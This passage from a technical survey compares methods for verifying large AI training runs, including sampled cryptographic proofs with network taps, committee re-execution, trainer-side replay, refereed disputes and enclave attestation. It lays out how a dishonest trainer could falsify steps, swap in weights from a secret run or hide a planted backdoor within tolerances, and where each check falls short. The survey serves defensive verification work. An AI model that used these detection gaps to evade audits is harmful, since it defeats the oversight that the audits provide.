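The auditor derives its random choices from a seed that it commits to before training and reveals only after signing. The trainer therefore cannot learn in advance which steps are safe to falsify, and the auditor cannot change its choices after seeing the record.

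### Why the commitments need an outside witness

The trainer produces all the commitments in the chain, so they do not show which machines did the work. Suppose an auditor is responsible for a cluster that is meant to be training model A. The trainer could train A somewhere else, publish a valid record of that run, and use the cluster for model B, and every proof about A would still pass.

The trainer could also invent part of the record. A proof about a single layer takes the layer's committed input as given, so a made-up input with a correctly calculated output would pass. The auditor would catch this only by checking the previous layer too.

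The design therefore adds a network tap, a device attached to the cluster's network cables and outside the trainer's control. The servers in the cluster, called nodes, exchange weights and gradients throughout training, and the tap hashes this traffic into a Merkle tree. If the run is exactly repeatable, the traffic in each step depends only on that step's inputs, so the trainer can reproduce it later and show that it matches the tree's root.

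Take a small network split across two nodes. The first node receives the inputs 1 and 2, multiplies them by the weights 3 and 4, and gets 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. ReLU leaves this unchanged, and the node sends 11 to the second one. If the auditor challenges this number, the trainer has to show that

- 1 and 2 are in the committed input,
- 3 and 4 are in the committed weights,
- 11 is the correct result and is in the committed output,
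- 11 is also at the right place in the message that the tap recorded.

If the trainer had committed to 12 as the output, the third check would fail. If it had also invented inputs that give 12, the arithmetic would be correct, but the tap would still have recorded 11.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose two kinds of tap. The stronger one is a passive device that the auditor owns and installs. The other, a programmable network card that signs its records, is easier to add to an existing cluster but more exposed to tampered firmware or a compromised supplier. Their security analysis assumes that the tap holds a secret key hidden from the auditor, so that the auditor cannot test guesses about the traffic. The two sides would still have to agree on how an auditor's device can keep a secret from the auditor. The analysis also does not cover a tap that is compromised or colludes with the trainer.

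Cankaya's design also uses taps, but mainly on the links that carry requests and responses in and out of a group of servers. He considers the internal links more expensive and difficult to tap because they carry much more data and tolerate less delay. The training design needs taps on those internal links and calls for hashing at 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second or more. Nvidia's BlueField-3 network card can hash about 10 GB per second.

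Someone also has to work out which bytes on the cable correspond to which numbers in the model. NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, has no stable public format for this, and many of its messages contain partial sums. The options are a modified version of NCCL, an extra software layer that produces a standard copy of each message, or a special mode supported by Nvidia.

### Stored weights

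To prove a step later, the trainer needs the weights from that step. A snapshot of Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight takes 810 GB, so storing the last 100 snapshots takes 81 TB. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this modest compared with the storage that large clusters already have.

However, the 81 TB covers only the weights. Checking an optimizer update also requires Adam's two running averages, which at four bytes each would bring the total to about 405 TB. The last 100 steps are also a small part of the run. If 100,000 steps took two months, the last 100 would take about an hour and a half.

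If the auditor samples the whole run after it ends, the trainer would have to keep all the data, or keep occasional checkpoints and repeat the training from the nearest one. The alternative is to divide the run into windows, each with its own secret seed, and finish the sampled proofs for each window before the trainer deletes that window's data. Proving a full step takes about seven hours, so with 90-minute windows the trainer would have to keep the data for challenged steps longer than the rest.

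If the trainer cannot produce the data for a sampled step, the auditor has to count this as a failure. If the auditor picked another step instead, the trainer could hide every false step by claiming to have lost its data.

### The challenge, the re-run and the proof

The auditor names a step, an array and some random positions in that array. The trainer loads the stored weights, repeats the relevant operations on its GPUs, and gives the results to a zkVM. The virtual machine runs only a public checking program, which compares the results with the commitments and recalculates the sampled entries.

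Emulating the GPU's arithmetic in an ordinary zkVM would take about 1,000 processor cycles for each multiplication and addition. The design therefore adds eight dedicated circuits, including the 90-constraint circuit for floating-point multiplication and addition. Others handle square roots, divisions, exponentials and the two hash functions. The trainer's commitments use Poseidon, a hash function designed for field arithmetic. The tap uses SHA-256. Proving SHA-256 takes about 100 times as many constraints, but hardware can compute it much faster.

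Even a "full-step" proof covers only a sample of the entries. For each matrix product, the auditor picks 4,605 random entries. If 1% of the entries are wrong, all the checks miss them with probability

- 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

But a product with 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns has about 34 million entries, so the auditor has about a 0.014% chance of detecting a single wrong one. For attention, the auditor samples only 500 entries, because the GPU does not save its intermediate results and each check has to recompute more of the work. If 1% of all the attention entries were wrong, the auditor would have a 0.7% chance of missing the error.

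This sampling makes the proof feasible. Checking every entry of every matrix product in one step would require about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, which would take roughly 170 years on 1,024 GPUs each processing a million constraints per second. The sampled version requires 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints and would take about seven hours. The trainer can prove the layers in parallel and combine the results into one proof of about 200 kB.

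### Training-side cost and proving cost

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the changes to the training process would add 2–10% to the cost of a Llama 3.1 405B run, or $2–10 million on a budget of $100 million. Most of this comes from making the run repeatable, which would add 1.6–8.2%. Hashing the intermediate arrays would add another 0.5–1.5%, assuming someone writes an optimised program for it. A simpler program would add 1.6–3.3%, raising the total to 3–12%. The estimate excludes the cost of buying the taps and any slowdown from making tensor parallelism repeatable.

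Proving is a separate cost and can take place on other machines. The suggested audit of a 100,000-step run mixes many small challenges with a few large ones:

| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of each | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
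| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. That is too little to achieve the detection rates in the earlier table. If 1% of the steps are false, ten full-step proofs have only about a 10% chance of covering one of them. The 10,000 single-operation checks would expose steps that are false throughout, but would probably miss steps with only one false operation. Proving 300 full steps would cost about $4.2 million, and proving 1,000 would cost $14 million, more than the highest estimate for the training side.

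A narrower audit of compute alone could cost as little as $15,000–25,000. It would consist of the genesis proof, about ten checks of the training inputs, and a count of the messages on the network. It would detect a larger model, much more data or extra steps, but not weights swapped in from a secret run.

The proving estimates could also be too low. The calculation for a full step assumes a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, but a step of 15.6 million tokens, as in the earlier estimate for Llama, would contain about 7,600 such sequences. A proof would have to cover more of them, or the auditor would have to sample among the sequences too, which would make a small change even harder to find. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the assumed proving speed, a rough figure, may be optimistic, and they have not yet measured how many constraints their floating-point circuit needs.

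### How far the design fits current practice

Llama 3.1 405B came out in 2024, and many large models since then have been built differently. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with dense pre-training because it is the simplest case and because every fine-tuned model descends from a pre-training run. The design would need an extension for each case it does not yet cover:

- Mixture-of-experts models: DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 choose which experts process each token while they run, so a specification cannot fix the computation in advance. The trainer would have to commit to every choice, prove that it selected the experts with the highest scores, and declare a rule for ties.
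- Reinforcement learning: the trainer would have to prove that the committed model produced each attempt at a task and that the reward was correct. The easiest place to start would be mathematics and coding, where a fixed rule can determine the reward.
- Several data centres: different parties may control the links between sites, and the records from all the taps have to agree despite delays and differences between clocks.
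- Traffic inside a node: the taps cannot see messages between GPUs in the same server, such as the partial results from tensor parallelism.

The GPUs could close the last gap by hashing their own traffic in a protected mode known as confidential computing. Nvidia's current version lacks the interface and the speed for this. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a verification workshop, confidential computing is also typically unsuitable for training the largest models, and it requires trust in the hardware's designer and manufacturer.

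Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. Their schedule depends on solving several of 13 open problems, including faster repeatable attention and the mapping from network traffic to model values. The riskiest is proving the backward pass in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. Kaizen has proved the backward pass of a 10-million-parameter network, but in finite-field arithmetic. The first target for native floating point is a language model with one million parameters, and failure could force a redesign of the whole protocol.

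The work since June has been mostly theoretical. One of the three researchers has received a grant to design and test protocols that require less computation and formalise them in languages such as Lean, according to Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026). An implementation team is supposed to build prototypes later. According to the grant proposal, the project is most likely to fail by finding only secure protocols that require too much computation to be practical, or practical ones that are open to attack. *OVIG* (2026) also commits to a training run with Merkle roots, but a committee then checks the run by replaying parts of the training, so no proof of the arithmetic is needed.

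## Re-execution, refereed disputes and attested hardware

An auditor can also check a training run by having selected steps repeated on ordinary chips, without any proof of the arithmetic. The trainer still commits to its weights and data as the run proceeds, and whoever repeats a step compares the result with those commitments. Repeating a step takes about as much computation as the step itself, whereas proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as much. But the auditor has to trust whoever repeats the step, or the hardware that does it.

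### Repeating parts of the run

Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, was an early version of this idea. The trainer periodically saves its weights and records which examples it used. The verifier reruns the segments in which the weights changed most and accepts the run if its results are close enough to the saved weights. Researchers later showed that a dishonest trainer could forge records that passed the first versions of this check.

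The verifier has to allow for some difference because its GPU may add numbers in a different order. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removed the difference in *Optimistic Verifiable Training* (2024). Their trainer computes in 64-bit floating point and rounds the results to 32 bits, which usually erases any disagreement between two GPUs. They can still disagree on values close to a rounding boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and round it to 2, while another got 2.5001 and rounded it to 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor follows the record. The auditor should then get the same bits, so it can compare hashes.

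*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method makes training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. It also produces 18 MB of rounding records per step, or 18 TB over a million steps. Nothing guarantees that the disagreements stay small enough for rounding to erase them. The auditor needs the data and the weights to repeat the steps, and anyone relying on the audit has to trust the auditor.

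*OVIG* instead measures how much honest runs differ. Before the job starts, someone repeats an honest run on different GPUs and records how much the gradients differ. The permitted limit is three times the largest differences recorded. The provider then trains the model, saving its weights periodically (every 2,000 steps, for example), and posts a Merkle root of the saved weights on a blockchain. After that, a public random number selects some of the intervals between saves, and each member of a committee reruns them from the saved weights.

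At the end of an interval, the member computes one gradient from its own weights and another from the provider's, using the same batch. It compares the whole distribution of differences with the limit, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights.

The tests covered four models, including Qwen3-4B and Stable Diffusion. The provider cheated by skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, or altering the inputs. The committee's check caught every falsified interval and rejected no honest ones. In a harder test, a provider that knew the limit pushed the gradients towards chosen wrong answers as far as the limit allowed. Without a check, this changed 86% of the targeted predictions in Qwen3-4B. With the limit, it changed none. A check based on proof-of-learning's distance measure let all the targeted changes through when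 the intervals were 2,000 steps long.

The limit may fit a new job less well. When the researchers set it with one dataset and applied it to another, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest intervals.

These detection results apply only to intervals that the committee repeats. If a five-member committee repeats 25 of the 500 intervals (5%) in a million-step run, the total overhead is 14.3%, including the committee's work. A single false interval then has a 95% chance of going undetected. The provider would have to falsify about 11% of the intervals for the committee to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. *OVIG* therefore requires a deposit that the provider loses if it is caught. For this job, the deposit would have to be about $493, or $2,436 if the committee repeated only 1% of the intervals.

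The 14.3% figure is a projection for a job that trains only 24.9 million of the model's 4 billion parameters. The client must trust that most committee members are honest. The members also see the training data and saved weights, so a developer that wants to keep either secret cannot use this method.

### Replay on the trainer's own machine

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) keeps the replay on the trainer's machine. A small program on that machine records every training step and has the machine repeat a random 1% of the steps. It derives the choice from the recorded result of each step, so the trainer cannot predict which steps will be repeated. The program signs the records and adds them to a certificate, which a verifier can check on a single processor core.

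Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program multiplies each weight matrix by fixed random directions and hashes the resulting fingerprint, which is much smaller. For example, the weights 3 and 4 and the direction (0.6, 0.8) give the fingerprint 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A trainer that changed one weight would have to change the other to keep the fingerprint at 5, for example by using 3.8 and 3.4. In a large matrix with many directions, it would have to change many weights at once, so comparing randomly chosen weights would probably expose the change.

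Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters. At the largest size, on two H100s, training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The system detected almost all changes to the data that were large enough for known poisoning attacks. They also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour without changing its fingerprint, but every altered model they report failed the check. A single false step can still escape detection because the program repeats a random sample of steps and has only a 1% chance of repeating that one.

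The certificate contains a hash of every short sequence of training tokens, so anyone who has a document can check whether the run used it. The verifier needs the starting and final weights but not the training procedure. The scheme would suit a developer that publishes its weights but not one that keeps them secret.

The weakest part is the program that signs the certificate, because it runs on a machine the trainer controls. In principle, a zkVM could prove that the program ran correctly. The fast version that Liu and Sharma timed relies on obfuscation instead, and they assume that the trainer can neither extract the program's keys nor change its code unnoticed. This may be enough for their public leaderboard of research results, but a company trying to avoid regulation would have much more reason to reverse-engineer the program.

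### Disputes between two providers

A client can also give the same job to two providers and investigate only if their answers differ. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, for ordinary programs, and some blockchain systems use it. Verde adapts it to neural networks. The client can be the referee, even if it has little computing power.

Suppose two providers train a model for a million steps from the same committed weights and report different final weights. The referee asks each for a hash of its weights at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the providers diverged later, and otherwise they diverged earlier. Each round halves the range, and 2²⁰ is just over a million, so about 20 rounds are enough to find a single step that both providers started with the same weights and finished with different ones.

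Verde needs fewer rounds because the providers send many hashes at a time. With 100 per round, three rounds cover a million steps. The providers save the model's weights only occasionally and repeat the disputed stretch to produce the next set of hashes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, saving the weights 20 times takes a few hundred gigabytes, and each provider repeats less than 6% of the run. Saving them 100 times takes a few terabytes but reduces this to about 1%.

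The referee then searches within the disputed step, which consists of operators such as matrix multiplications and additions. For each operator, the providers list hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash that a provider already gave for the step is the Merkle root of this list, so it cannot change the list during the dispute. The referee finds the first operator on which the lists differ and settles the dispute according to the difference:

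- If the providers used different operators or connected them differently, the referee checks which version matches the client's model.
- If they used different inputs, the referee checks which input matches the starting weights, the data or the output of an earlier operator on which both agree.
- If they had the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee computes that one operator.

A single operator can need a hundredth or less of the computing resources that the whole model needs. If the operator is still too large, the referee can divide it further, for example by splitting a matrix product into matrix-vector products.

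If at least one provider is honest, the referee accepts the correct result. If both are dishonest, the client accepts a false answer, either because they give the same one and no dispute arises, or because they give different ones and the referee exposes only one of them. The providers therefore have to be independent, which is difficult to ensure if they rent machines from the same data centre.

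Honest providers also have to get identical bits on different hardware, or rounding differences would lead to disputes. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. On an A100, it makes training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer and LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter one take 126% longer. With two providers each doing the full job, the total compute is about 3.3 times that of a single run without RepOps for the training and 4.5 times for the fine-tuning. On an older T4 GPU, training the smaller model takes 374% longer. These timings cover the library but not a complete dispute. RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per provider, so it cannot yet handle a large training run.

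Refereed delegation suits a client that rents computing power better than it suits an auditor examining a secretive developer. The developer would have to give its code, data and starting weights to a competitor or another outside company, and someone would have to pay for a second training run.

### What attested hardware signs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operator's own software. The chip computes a hash of the program when loading it. The program can add a short result, such as a test score and the hash of the weights it used. The chip then produces an attestation, which is a statement containing the program's hash and the result, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.

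An auditor checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the program it approved. If the signature is valid, the hashes match and the enclave is secure, the approved program produced the result. The program can use the chip's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so nobody has to rewrite it as a circuit.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies attested hardware to AI safety benchmarks. The developer can load its weights into an enclave, the auditor can load the questions, and only the score comes out, so neither has to reveal its data to the other. In an evaluation verified by cryptographic proof, the developer sees the questions.

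A simpler device, the Trusted Platform Module, is already on the motherboards of most servers. It records hashes of the firmware and system files as the machine starts, but it doesn't isolate a running program as an enclave does. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) used one to link the code and data of a fine-tuning job to the resulting weights. Their prototype did not cover training from scratch, and no third party had audited it.

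### Replaying a GPU run inside an enclave

Training a model entirely inside an enclave can be very slow. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training ViT-Large, a small image model, on 2,048 examples took 211 seconds inside a processor's enclave, compared with 6.8 seconds for ordinary training. The paper's larger models did not fit in the enclave's 16 GB of memory.

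Their system, AFTUNE, therefore trains at near-normal speed on GPUs and uses the enclave only for checking. It is for customers who fine-tune a company's proprietary model on that company's machines:

1. The provider divides the run into blocks, for example four layers over eight steps.
2. During training, it saves and hashes the values that pass between blocks, including the weights and optimizer state, and sends the hashes to the customer.
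3. After the run, the customer chooses some blocks at random.
4. An enclave on the provider's side repeats each chosen block and compares the results with the saved values and their hashes.
5. The enclave sends the customer an attested result without revealing the weights.

Recording the blocks adds 14–32% to the training time of Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. Larger blocks reduce this overhead but take longer to check. Each check takes 25 to 84 seconds and runs on a CPU, so the GPUs can continue with other work. At the middle setting, the records take up 213.5 GB per 2,048 examples, or about 104 TB for a million examples. The provider can delete most of them once the customer has chosen the blocks to check.

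The enclave's processor rounds differently from the training GPU, so the enclave has to accept small differences between their results. Jin and colleagues tested whether a provider could hide an attack within these differences. Planting a backdoor during training required changes to the weights orders of magnitude larger than the normal differences. In BF16 inference, however, the normal differences were about as large as the changes needed to alter an answer, so they recommend at least 32-bit precision for checking inference.

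All these guarantees depend on the chip maker designing the enclave correctly, protecting its signing keys and refusing to certify false ones. An auditor in one country may be unwilling to rely on a manufacturer in another. Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)*, note that enclaves have had exploitable flaws. An attacker that obtained a signing key could attest to a computation that never took place. This is a particular concern in an audit, where the party with a reason to cheat usually has physical control of the machine. The auditor could have chips from two manufacturers repeat the same block, so that a flaw in one would not be enough to fake the result.

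### Comparing the methods

The overheads below are not directly comparable, because they cover different workloads and some include work on separate machines.

| Method | Trust needed | Privacy | Overhead | Largest demonstrated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Cryptographic assumptions and correct proof software | Can hide weights and data | Proving takes about 72 times the GPU time of inference, or 1,000 times that of a fine-tuning step | 400 billion parameters for inference, 13 billion for a fine-tuning step |
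| Sampled proof | The same, plus a network tap | Can hide weights and data | 2–10% on the training side, plus 0.33% of the training budget for proving (estimates) | None, as nobody has built the design |
| Re-execution by a committee, *OVIG* | An honest majority of the committee | Committee sees weights and data | 14.3% in total (projected) | 4 billion parameters, with 24.9 million of them trained in the cost estimate |
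| Re-execution by the trainer, Liu and Sharma | An obfuscated program that the trainer cannot break | Verifier sees starting and final weights | Up to 19% on the training machines | 2.02 billion parameters |
| Dispute, Arun and colleagues | At least one honest provider | Both providers see weights and data | 3.3–4.5 times the bare computation in total, on A100s | 8 billion parameters, for LoRA fine-tuning with RepOps |
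| Attestation with replay, Jin and colleagues | The chip maker and a secure enclave | Provider sees both, customer does not see weights | 14–32% on the training machines | 14 billion parameters |
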